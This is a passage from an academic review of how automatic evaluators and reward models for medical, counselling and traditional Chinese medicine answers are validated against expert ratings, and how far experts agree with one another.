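Researchers can test an automatic evaluator by having experts rate the same answers and measuring how closely the two sets of ratings agree. This requires only experts willing to give an opinion, so it can be done without a settled right answer. But the result depends heavily on which answers the researchers choose, and on whether they compare the experts' ratings with the evaluator's scores or with the labels it learned from.

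### Agreement with graders on familiar questions

In *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), Giuffrè, You and colleagues trained a model to grade advice on upper gastrointestinal bleeding, an emergency with detailed clinical guidelines. They worked with five senior guideline authors to write 13 questions, such as at what haemoglobin level a patient needs a transfusion. Language models answered each question many times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four medical experts graded the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. An answer passed only if it was free of errors, addressed the question and covered every critical point. The researchers then trained a small language model with 350 million parameters on 7,150 graded answers to predict whether an answer would pass.

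Giuffrè and colleagues tested the scorer on 1,430 answers from each of two systems whose answers had not been used to train it. Its ratings matched the experts' on 87.9% of answers from a version of GPT-4 that consults the guidelines, and on 81.8% from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on them. They call the GPT-4o test external validation, but both systems answered the same 13 questions that the scorer had trained on. A scorer could do well by learning what a good answer to each of these questions looks like, without being able to grade answers to new questions.

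The results for GPT-4o also vary a great deal with temperature:

| Temperature | Answers the experts accepted | Accepted answers that the scorer passed | Inaccurate answers that the scorer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 89.3% | 72.6% | 89.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 65.0% | 75.3% | 96.4% |
| Above 1.6 | 4.3% | 90.9% | 99.6% |

At the highest temperatures, nearly every answer was wrong and the scorer rejected almost all of them, which raises its overall agreement with the experts. A hospital would have little reason to use those settings. Below a temperature of 1.2, the figures imply that the scorer agreed with the experts on about 74% of answers, whereas a rule that passed every answer would have agreed on 89%. The scorer is still a more useful filter than that rule because about 98% of the answers it passed were accurate, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the accurate ones.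 Using the scorer to choose the best of five answers raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.3% below 1.2, compared with about 65% to 80% in the middle range of temperatures.

Giuffrè and colleagues also collected 117 questions that trainee doctors had asked during simulated emergencies. They write that a gap remains between the scorer and human graders on these questions, and they don't claim the scorer would work on entirely different clinical ones.

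### Predicting labels better than experts endorse them

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) trained two scorers to choose the better of two replies to a counselling client. The scorers matched the labels on 98.1% and 97.8% of held-out pairs from the PsyCoPref dataset, close to the 98.52% accuracy reported for the TCM prescription scorer. But two psychotherapists who judged 200 pairs from the same dataset matched its labels only 88.5% of the time on average.

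GPT-4o produced the preference labels in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. They collected 26,483 client messages and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each one as a therapist. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that experts in social work and psychiatry had helped to write, including empathy, clarity, safety and support for the client's autonomy. Zhang and colleagues treated the reply with the higher average rating as the better one and discarded pairs whose averages differed by less than 1 point. For the test set, they paired only the best and worst of the four replies to each message. Applying the same minimum gap left 2,324 pairs from 3,291 messages.

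A scorer therefore does well on this test by predicting GPT-4o's preferences where they were clear. If GPT-4o tends to favour replies that dwell on the client's feelings, a scorer can learn this tendency from 34,329 training pairs, which improves its test accuracy whether or not therapists share the tendency. The therapists had no such training and used their own judgement, so a scorer might predict GPT-4o's preferences better than they could.

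Other models' results on the test set support this explanation. The best general-purpose reward model, which was not trained on PsyCoPref, was 87.3% accurate and the best prompted language model 88.2%, both close to the therapists' 88.5%. Much of the rise to 98% probably comes from learning how GPT-4o in particular rates replies.

One therapist matched the labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. If both always chose one of the two replies, these totals determine how their choices overlapped:

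| | Therapist B matches the label | Therapist B rejects the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist A matches the label | 164 | 20 | 184 |
| Therapist A rejects the label | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Both therapists preferred the "worse" reply in 10 pairs, or 5%. On pairs like these, the test counts a scorer as correct when it matches GPT-4o's label and contradicts both therapists. A scorer that disagrees with the labels only 1.9% of the time must match GPT-4o's label on most such pairs.

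If the 200 pairs are typical, the same figures imply that the scorer must agree with the therapists on between 86.6% and 90.4% of pairs (88.5% plus or minus 1.9 points). That is about as often as the therapists agreed with each other (87%), so the scorer may be a reasonable substitute for a therapist on these pairs, although the 98% is not evidence of this. Agreement may also be lower on pairs that nobody has filtered for a clear difference. When Zhang and colleagues compared their trained counselling model's replies with GPT-4o's, GPT-4o and the therapists made the same choice in 82.5% of 200 pairs, though with samples of this size the difference from 88.5% could be due to chance.

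### Ranking systems and rating single replies

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared judge models' scores with experts' scores. They used 1,000 client messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

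The judges' average scores were higher than the experts' in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality. The largest gap was for empathy, where GPT-4o averaged 4.78 and the experts 3.96. If a clinic set a minimum empathy score using the experts' ratings and then had GPT-4o apply it, too many replies would pass.

For empathy, the four judges put the systems in much the same order as the experts but gave them higher scores. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs) with the experts were between 0.84 and 0.91 for consistency, but only between 0.29 and 0.50 for absolute agreement, which drops when one rater's scores are uniformly higher than another's.

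However, Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICCs. Each ICC therefore compares averages for only nine systems, and the confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-4o on empathy, the interval for consistency runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

Agreement on single replies was weaker. GPT-4o's mean squared error for empathy was 1.39, of which 0.67 comes from scoring 0.82 points higher than the experts on average. Subtracting 0.82 from every score would correct the average, but the remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points per reply. Whether GPT-4o is a worse judge than another expert depends on how much two experts would differ on the same reply.

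Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found a similar gap when they compared judge models with one another. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 language models to 100 writing tasks, at 11 temperatures. The judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), but the correlation between their scores for individual answers averaged only 0.72. Such judges are therefore safer for ranking systems than for checking the advice given to one patient.

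Safety had some of the lowest ICCs in the mental-health benchmark, from 0.26 to 0.69 for consistency. This may partly be because the experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little real variation for the judges to detect. The result doesn't establish whether judges catch dangerous replies, so Badawi and colleagues' recommendation to keep human oversight for safety is sensible.

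### Equal agreement with less caution

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues recruited a larger panel for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for German medical students. Five language models answered each question, giving 19,000 answers. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600, and the tenth added a vote where those two disagreed. Nine judge models rated all the answers by the same criteria. Both the physicians and the judge models had access to the flashcard's answer.

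Even with that answer in front of them, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of only 0.61. This figure is not a fair benchmark for the judges, because Philipp and colleagues compared each judge with the majority of the ten physicians, which smooths out individual quirks. They therefore also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to that average with 0.694 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.75). GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.616, and the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.327. Philipp and colleagues caution that overlapping intervals do not establish that Gemini 3 Flash is equivalent to a physician.

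Gemini 3 Flash was much less cautious than the physicians. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, which would be about 110 of the 800 answers in the hardest group. Gemini gave a definite verdict on every answer in the benchmark. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation. The physicians' kappa of 0.709 covers only answers they felt able to judge, while Gemini's 0.694 covers every answer. That makes Gemini's agreement more impressive, but because it never abstained, nobody using its verdicts could tell which ones to send to a specialist.

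Some of the physicians' caution may reflect who was on the panel. According to the paper's list of contributors, eight of the ten work in neurology departments, and a neurologist may sensibly decline a question about childbirth that a language model can answer from textbook knowledge. A hospital would want a judge to abstain on the answers it would otherwise get wrong, but Philipp and colleagues note that abstention rates alone can't show whether it does. Gemma 3 4B abstained often, on 6.4% of answers, and was still the weakest judge.

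### Agreement on surface features

Evaluators can also agree because they all respond to the same superficial features. Song and colleagues describe an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company that projected 300% annual growth in after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation and missed the ban.

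Song and colleagues then had each judge, before scoring, write down what an expert would know about the task, list features that might sway it unduly, and draw up its own scoring criteria. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning the policy constraints into an advantage. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on answers by DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 on answers by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from fluency, formatting and a confident tone.

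A simpler explanation for part of the fall is that the judges had originally shared a checklist, and afterwards each used its own criteria. In a further experiment, Song and colleagues gave all the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but had each judge write its own criteria under them. The correlations were then 0.54 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.70 for Qwen3-235B, fairly close to the original figures. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from using the same headings.

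The differences between fields are better evidence that domain knowledge matters. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, which have established professional standards, and fell by 0.06 in literature. If the preparatory stage had only added noise, agreement should have fallen everywhere. No experts rated these answers, so the study can't establish which scores were more accurate. In medicine, more knowledge might similarly increase agreement among judges on when to transfuse a bleeding patient, where guidelines exist, and reduce it on a traditional Chinese medicine prescription.

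### The case for a scorer as one more expert

The best argument for using learned reward models as evaluators doesn't require knowing the right answer. Hospitals and researchers already act on one qualified expert's opinion, even though a colleague might have disagreed. If a reward model's ratings match experts' ratings as closely as the experts' ratings match each other, replacing one expert with the model should change the ratings no more than replacing that expert with a colleague. Someone who would trust the colleague then needs a reason not to trust the model.

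The scorer also takes far less expert time. In the study by Badawi and colleagues, an expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to review a conversation and its ten replies. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 conversations would take roughly 8,000 to 17,000 hours.

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, provide the most favourable evidence for this argument. Panels of two specialists agreed on their own diagnoses for 300 cases from South African public hospitals. They then scored 300 diagnoses by language models and 30 by ward doctors from 1 to 5 on the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the safety of treating the patient accordingly and, for the language models only, the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, and Rouillard and colleagues averaged the models' scores to form a "jury".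 Separate panels of specialists re-scored 30 of the language models' diagnoses.

On those 30, the jury's rankings of the diagnoses were closer to the first panels' rankings than the re-scoring panels' were. Its rank correlation was higher by between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the quality scored. The jury's scores were stricter than the specialists', so Rouillard and colleagues fitted a curve to convert them to the specialists' scale. After this adjustment, the jury matched or outperformed the re-scoring panels on every measure of error and agreement the researchers used.

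The jury also made fewer severe errors than the re-scoring panels did, on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses compared with 16.7%. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least 3 points higher.

### Which errors, on which cases

The comparison of severe errors has three weaknesses. The re-scoring panels saw only 30 diagnoses, so their 16.7% probably represents 2 errors among 12 dangerous diagnoses. The definition of a severe error also favours strict evaluators, because a judge that gave every diagnosis a safety score of 1 would never make one, however many false alarms it raised. Finally, the jury's 4.2% comes from its original scores, which are stricter and generally lower than the adjusted scores that closely match the specialists' average.

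An evaluator can also repeat the same errors. Suppose physicians and a scorer each give the wrong verdict on 12% of answers. If three physicians err independently, their majority verdict is wrong only about 4% of the time. Asking the same scorer three times leaves the error rate at about 12%. Physicians who trained together share some errors too, but a hospital can seek another opinion from a physician with different training.

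Combining different language models may not help much. At least one of the three jury models made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those. In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of judges. The one they found used five models and had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Judges may also make errors by favouring their own answers or those of related models. In MedQADE, four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A bias of that size could reverse a ranking, since the two best models were only about 9 points apart by the physicians' marks. But this comparison doesn't account for how leniently each judge marks other models' answers, so a judge that is lenient towards all models would appear to favour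 itself. Rouillard and colleagues did adjust for how high each judge scored overall, and found that judges favoured models from their own company by at most 0.04 points on the 5-point scale.

The choice of cases matters just as much, because these studies mostly compare evaluators with experts on cases where the experts' disagreement is limited or already settled. Giuffrè and colleagues chose a condition with strong guidelines, Zhang and colleagues discarded pairs with similar scores, and Philipp and colleagues excluded the 2% of answers on which the physicians reached no majority. Rouillard and colleagues gave their jury the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer. The panels had disagreed with the ward doctors' diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, partly because the researchers had deliberately selected many difficult ones. The jury only had to judge how close a proposed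 diagnosis came to the panel's, not who was right in those disputes.

Agreement may also not hold for another system's answers, even when the questions stay the same. At temperatures below 1.2, the bleeding scorer passed 90% of the accurate answers from the GPT-4 system but only 72.6% of those from the GPT-4o system. It rejected 67% of the inaccurate answers from the GPT-4 system and 89.3% of those from the GPT-4o system. A hospital that switched to the GPT-4o system after testing the scorer on the GPT-4 system would have found it much stricter than expected.

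A convincing test of the traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) prescription scorer would have to compare its scores with ratings by physicians from other hospitals and schools of practice, using disputed prescriptions from the systems it is meant to grade. If the scorer agreed well only with physicians from the hospital that trained it, it could replace an additional rater from that hospital, but not a physician from another school.

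## Studies of how far experts agree with one another

A scorer that reproduces one physician's ratings will contradict a second physician wherever the two differ. Researchers measure how often experts differ by having several of them judge the same cases independently. Some of these studies also give evidence about why experts differ, which a developer needs to know before deciding how to handle conflicting labels.

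### Traditional Chinese medicine and Kampo

Grant, Schnyer and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes*, had two practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine examine 27 people in Sydney whose blood sugar was raised but below the diabetic range. The practitioners had trained at the same university. Both read the questionnaire each patient had completed, and they usually interviewed the patient within an hour of each other. They named the same main pattern for 19 of the 27 patients (70%). Three patterns accounted for most of the diagnoses, so the practitioners would have agreed on about a third of patients by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.81 because there were so few patients. Most patients also received a secondary pattern, which can change the choice of herbs,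 and the practitioners agreed on the full diagnosis for only 41% of patients.

Agreement was much lower when the practitioners had more patterns to choose from. Oliveira and Ferreira (2015), in *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, used software to invent patients by drawing symptoms and signs at random from a textbook's description of a pattern. Six physiotherapists in Rio de Janeiro, all with postgraduate training in acupuncture, read each patient's description and chose one of 73 patterns and up to eight acupuncture points. Kappa for the pattern was 0.17 in one group of 30 patients and 0.19 in another. Iota, a related statistic, was 0.03 and 0.04 for the acupuncture points, barely above chance. Some of the disagreement about points may be harmless, because TCM has no fixed set of points for each pattern.

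Maeda-Minami, Yoshino and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Kampo Diagnosis for Chronic Diseases*, split the diagnosis into three scales. Three Kampo specialists read files on 64 patients and classified each patient on all three. Agreement, measured with a coefficient that corrects for chance differently from kappa, ranged from 0.71 on a scale with three options to 0.25 on one with seven. The specialists worked at the same centre, and the researchers had picked patients with a typical pattern on the seven-option scale, so agreement might be lower among specialists elsewhere or on ordinary patients.

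*Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) reports on a simpler task, judging a single physical sign. Ten physicians classified photographs of 15 tongues as thin, normal or enlarged, and all ten agreed on only four tongues. The published Krippendorff's alpha is 0.73, but the ratings printed in the article don't quite support it. Lo and colleagues say they treated every mismatch as equally serious, which gives an alpha of about 0.54. Counting thin against enlarged as a larger mismatch than thin against normal gives about 0.71.

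| Study | Raters and cases | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | 10 physicians, 15 photographs | Tongue size (3 options) | alpha 0.73 as published |
| Maeda-Minami and colleagues | 3 specialists, 64 files | Deficiency or excess (3 options) | Gwet's AC2 0.71 |
| Maeda-Minami and colleagues | 3 specialists, 64 files | Cold or heat (4 options) | Gwet's AC1 0.54 |
| Maeda-Minami and colleagues | 3 specialists, 64 files | Qi, blood and fluid (7 options) | Gwet's AC1 0.25 |
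| Grant and colleagues | 2 practitioners, 27 patients | Main pattern | kappa 0.56 |
| Oliveira and Ferreira | 6 practitioners, 60 simulated patients | Pattern (73 options) | kappa 0.17 and 0.19 |
| Oliveira and Ferreira | 6 practitioners, 60 simulated patients | Acupuncture points | iota 0.03 and 0.04 |

The coefficients correct for chance in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that practitioners agree most on narrow questions with few options. Herbal prescriptions, by contrast, allow many combinations and doses, and none of these four studies measured agreement on them. Reliable labels for training a TCM prescription scorer are therefore probably harder to get than reliable labels for any judgement in the table. However, rating a finished prescription as suitable or unsuitable is easier than writing one, so practitioners might agree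 more on ratings.

In earlier work, Maeda-Minami and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of questionnaire. It predicted specialists' diagnoses on the two simpler scales 70% to 90% of the time, which they describe as comparable to the agreement between specialists.

### Psychiatrists rating replies about mental health

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, likelihood of harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply acknowledges the limits of a language model. Despite this practice, their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation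 coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

On replies about suicide, the three psychiatrists' ratings lay on average 0.60 points from their mean, so the low ICCs don't mean that the ratings were wildly different. For comparison, the average distance is 0.67 points for ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and 0.44 points for ratings of 4, 4 and 5. The ICC is low partly because the replies were so similar. For example, one psychiatrist's average rating was above 4.7 on both harm qualities. But a developer choosing between two current language models has to compare replies in this narrow range, where the psychiatrists' labels give little guidance.

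The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602, marginally above suicide (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). Jafari and colleagues nevertheless write that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Disagreement was lowest for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The psychiatrists therefore did disagree more about some of the most dangerous topics, but the difference may be small.

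When rating replies for boundaries, one psychiatrist, expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while expert A's average was 3.8. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. In an interview, C explained that a reply earned a high rating only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Each applied a clear rule consistently, so reading the replies more carefully would not have made their ratings agree.

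A more specific rubric might have helped. If it included a question about whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, A and C would presumably give the same answer. They would still disagree about whether a good reply has to state this, but a developer could see that this was the disputed point and decide it openly.

Jafari and colleagues also make a broader claim, that each psychiatrist has a coherent clinical outlook. Psychiatrist A looked first for potential harm, B asked whether the reply would encourage someone to keep seeking help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because the interviews took place after the rating, when the psychiatrists could have found good reasons for scores they had given on instinct. Also, with only one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can tell an outlook from a personal habit.

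Jafari and colleagues also interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger, which contradicts the rubric. The rubric makes 5 the best score on every quality, so high harm scores would mean that C considered the replies safer than the other two did. The explanation of C as a uniformly demanding critic depends on which reading is right.

### Physicians applying yes-or-no criteria

Physicians answer narrower questions in HealthBench, a large benchmark for medical conversations. Each physician reads a conversation and a language model's reply, then decides whether the reply meets one specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

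Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the judgements among its sources. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of it and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They call the remaining 81.8% the case-level residual and interpret it as mostly inconsistency in how physicians respond to particular cases.

However, the model has no term for the case itself. Suppose one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, and every physician judges both correctly. Their verdicts on the two replies differ because the replies differ, but the model puts that difference in the residual along with any disagreement. The published figures allow a rough separation. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance among physicians who judge the same case is half the probability that two of them differ, which is about 0.22:

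variance within a case = ½ × 0.22 = 0.11

Disagreement about the same case accounts for about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves at most about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points as disagreement. The remaining points, at least 23, are real differences between cases on which physicians agree.

Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that other researchers found between clinicians, and call the second figure substantially higher. This comparison is misleading because the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in leniency, so a low value is a good sign. The figure comparable to an ICC is the 39% of variance that does not come from disagreement within a case, or about 0.39.

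General leniency mattered much less here than among Jafari's psychiatrists, possibly because of the form of the question. "Boundaries" leaves each rater to decide what a good reply requires, whereas a HealthBench criterion partly specifies this. Physicians still interpreted the criteria differently. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion, those standards accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criteria.

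Missing information was associated with more disagreement. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had classified the uncertainty in the user's message. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty came from unsettled medical evidence, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

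The physicians in HealthBench judged whether a reply met a criterion, so their agreement does not show that doctors agree about treatment when the evidence is unsettled. Two physicians who would prescribe different drugs can agree that a reply meets a criterion for acknowledging uncertainty. Incomplete messages may also come with criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asks for the right details. The comparison reports no adjustment for this, so the missing facts may explain only part of the increase in disagreement. In any case, the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

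HealthBench also reports that GPT-4.1, acting as a judge model, reproduces the physicians' verdicts with a macro F1 of 0.709, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this probably reflects the limit set by physicians' disagreement more than a weakness of the model. If physicians pass 77% of cases and any two of them differ on 22%, one physician's verdicts would have a macro F1 of about 0.69 against another's, which is close to GPT-4.1's score.

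It is unclear whether a judge model could agree with physicians much more often than they agree with one another. Suppose a model always gave the verdict most physicians would give. If physicians split evenly on 44% of cases and were unanimous on the rest, the model would match a randomly chosen physician 78% of the time, no more often than another physician would. If about one physician in eight dissented on every case, it would match 87% of the time. In both situations, two physicians would disagree on 22% of cases. About 94% of the cases in HealthBench have exactly two ratings, too few to distinguish cases that divide physicians evenly from cases with an occasional dissenter.

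### Why the experts disagree

Some disagreement is plain error, and the clearest evidence comes from the simulated TCM patients. Software had generated each patient from a known pattern, so Oliveira and Ferreira could count mistakes. Their raters identified the intended pattern only 21.7% of the time. Missing information can't fully explain this. In one group of 30 patients, a diagnostic program had identified every pattern correctly from the same symptoms and signs, yet the raters' kappa there was only 0.17. The raters could also consult the textbook used to build the cases. However, the program had the textbook's full lists in memory, and a practitioner who learned from another book might have reason to choose differently. The study therefore measures error against one textbook and doesn't show whether a patient would be worse off.

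Experts also contradict themselves, and differences of principle between experts can't explain this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. In another study they cite, agreement on atypia was 48%. If pathologists are nearly as inconsistent with themselves as with others, much of the disagreement between them is probably random. No one rated the same case twice in Jafari and colleagues' study or in HealthBench, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in either was random.

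Missing or unequal information best explains part of the disagreement in Sydney. Grant and colleagues compared the practitioners' notes and found that patients had sometimes told one practitioner something they did not tell the other. The practitioners also read tongues and pulses differently, which could be error, and gave different weight to the same symptoms, which could reflect different principles. The specialists in the Kampo study did not have the full pulse and abdominal findings. Maeda-Minami and colleagues say that adding physical examination findings raised agreement on two of their three scales, but they don't publish the figures. This fits the HealthBench result and Hanaoka and colleagues' argument that experts agree less on incomplete files than they would in a clinic.

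The boundaries ratings are the best evidence of principled difference, because A and C saw the same replies and followed consistent rules that they could state. The other qualities have no comparable pair of stated rules, and ratings from three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how common each outlook is. Jafari and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the disagreement in their study generally reflects principle and not measurement error. They themselves describe the study as proof that such disagreement exists and call for replication with other panels.

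These explanations for disagreement call for different remedies. A rater's slip should not influence the scorer at all, and a missing fact should be added to the description of the state. A principled difference is information about the profession, and a developer who removes it is favoring one side of the dispute.

### Training and adjudication

The usual response to disagreement is to train raters to a common standard. Mist, Ritenbaugh and Aickin (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire-Based Diagnosis and Training on Inter-Rater Reliability*, evaluated training for ten TCM practitioners who were diagnosing patients with a jaw joint disorder. The training focused on diagnosing from a questionnaire and developing consensus. Zhang, Singh and colleagues reported in 2008 that training improved agreement on TCM diagnoses of rheumatoid arthritis patients. As Lo and colleagues point out, that study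 used the raw proportion of agreement, uncorrected for chance. Training could raise this proportion by leading practitioners to give most patients the same common diagnosis.

It matters more whether trained raters are more often right or only more alike, and chance correction would not settle this. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can lead experts to conform, so that their labels no longer express independent judgement. Simulated patients offer a way to check. If training raised Oliveira and Ferreira's raters from 21.7% to, say, 60% correct on new patients, it would have removed errors, at least by the textbook's standard. There is no such test for boundaries. If training taught A to apply C's rule, the ICC would rise, but only because the trainers had decided the dispute in C's favour.

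Labels from trained raters contradict one another less, so a scorer can predict them more accurately. A developer who reports higher accuracy after training the raters should therefore report which standard the raters learned and who chose it. The developers of the TCM prescription scorer report no agreement figure for the 15 physicians who labelled its data, so readers can't tell how much disagreement there was for training to remove.

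In adjudication, raters discuss each disputed case until they agree, or a senior expert decides. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped their psychiatrists, because it assumes that discussion can uncover a correct answer. As expert B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their doubt seems justified for boundaries, since A and C already understood the replies and agreeing would have meant giving up a rule. But Jafari and colleagues did not try adjudication, and on other qualities a psychiatrist might have changed a rating after a colleague pointed out an overlooked sentence.

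Discussion helps when raters hold different facts. If a patient mentions night sweats to only one practitioner, sharing notes gives both the same evidence. Grant and colleagues mention a stricter version that O'Brien and Birch proposed for clinical trials, in which two practitioners examine each patient and treatment begins only once they agree. This makes the diagnoses in a trial more consistent, but a trial that left out patients on whom the practitioners never agreed would not show how well the treatment works for them.

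Researchers can learn more from adjudication if they keep the ratings from before and after the discussion, along with the reason for each change. With only a consensus label, they can't distinguish a rater who corrected an error, such as overlooking a pregnancy, from one who deferred to a professor and may have corrected nothing.

### Scoring against particular experts

Developers can also preserve the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start and keeping their ratings separate. A developer can then train a scorer to predict a rating r_j(s, a) for each expert j, instead of one match score r(s, a). For a reply that suggests seeing a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI, such a scorer might predict 4 points for boundaries from A and 2 from C, whereas the average of 3 would describe neither opinion. Jafari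 and colleagues point to jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, as one way to learn from dissenting raters without averaging their ratings.

Predicting each expert's judgements separately requires a lot of data from each expert. HealthBench has an average of about 327 judgements per physician, or fewer than ten for each of its 34 criteria. Developers can pool data across physicians and estimate only how each one departs from the group, but they would then have few judgements to establish that a physician holds an unusual view. Correcting only for how strict each expert is would not be enough. Adding 1.7 points to all of C's boundaries ratings would make C's average equal to A's, but C would still have given nearly every reply the same score. A model of one expert will also learn that expert's errors. Having the experts rate some cases twice would help identify views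 that change from week to week, which are poor targets for prediction.

Someone must still decide whose predicted rating counts. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits that purpose. In the Moment, an emergency triage programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a related approach and measured alignment with chosen decision-makers. Suppose one medic treats the most severely injured first and another gives priority to those most likely to survive. Researchers can measure how closely a system matches either medic without settling which medic is right. A hospital can use the result to check whether the system decides as the chosen medic would, but not to justify choosing that medic. A close match on familiar emergencies also may not carry over to new ones.

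Jafari and colleagues observe that strict boundaries may protect some users from relying too much on a language model, but may also drive away those who have little other access to help. The panel in their study included only psychiatrists. Patients and carers might make this trade-off differently, and a scorer trained on the panel's ratings could not represent their views.

Jafari and colleagues make the more cautious proposal of extra human review when experts strongly disagree. This is practical for cases that several experts have already rated. For new cases, software would have to predict where experts will disagree, and Borgohain and Mariathas had little success with this in HealthBench. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model using simple features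 such as the length of the reply reached 0.58, and models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. They cite an AUC of 0.78 from earlier work on eye photographs of people with diabetes, so prediction may be easier when experts grade standard images. For open-ended medical advice, a hospital would currently need a second expert's rating to find most of the disputed cases.

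## What theory says about scorers trained and tested on divided opinion

Developers often pool conflicting labels and train one scorer on all of them. Simple calculations show what such a scorer will learn and how well it can do on a test. Many of its problems would remain even with unlimited labels of the same kind and perfect training.

### What a scorer learns from a split

Suppose 60% of physicians always prefer prescription X to prescription Y, and 40% always prefer Y. A developer picks a physician at random for each comparison, so X wins 60% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model gives X a probability p of winning, the average loss is

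L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, and the model reaches that probability when

r(s, X) − r(s, Y) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

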